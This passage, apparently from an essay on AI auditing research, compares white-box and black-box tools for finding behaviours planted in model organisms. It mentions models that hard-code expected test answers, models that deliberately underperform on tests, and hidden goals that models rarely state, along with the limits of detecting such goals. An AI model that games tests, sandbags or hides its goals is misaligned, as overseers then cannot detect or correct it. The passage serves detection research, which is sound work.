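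White-box tools only add to what an investigator can do, so they should not have hurt an ideal observer. They hurt this investigator partly by distracting it. When the experimenters tried to make models more honest by changing the models' internal activity, the models often reported faults they didn't have, and the investigator followed false leads.

The investigator also failed to interpret some good evidence. Some models dealt with impossible programming problems by writing in the answers that the tests expected. A sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's activity into features that people can often interpret, picked out features related to the input and output formats of competitive programming. This was evidence about the relevant part of the model, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code and didn't come up with the right hypothesis.

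The same tool, the sparse autoencoder, helped with one version of the model that was sceptical about AI regulation. The investigator found the scepticism in 1 of 16 runs through conversation alone, and in 8 of 16 with the sparse autoencoder added. Two of the tools that didn't look inside the model each raised this to 15, so the investigator could have found this behaviour without the internal evidence.

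These comparisons may not hold for goals that nobody planted. *How to train your model organism* (2026) reports an audit of another set of purpose-built models, in which black-box success was strongly correlated (0.79) with how often a model stated its bias, so black-box tools may do worse on a system that never mentions its goal. In an earlier game run by Taylor and colleagues, black-box access wasn't enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests.

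Planted behaviours may also be unusually easy to find by looking inside a model. Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow training changes a small, readable part of a network, while behaviours that emerge in other ways might be more spread out. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) adds that results can vary a lot with how researchers trained the model, and that it is unclear whether tools that help with planted behaviours also help with natural ones.

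People also supply the labels used to decide who wins these games. One planted behaviour was growing more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. Summaries of test conversations described this directly, but the investigator interpreted it as sycophancy, a tendency to tell people what they want to hear, and so missed the planted behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues could count this as a mistake because they had written down the behaviour before training the model. If the same enthusiasm had emerged without being planted, an auditor would have had to decide whether to call it a habit, sycophancy or a wish for approval. Which description was shortest would depend partly on the concepts the auditor started with.
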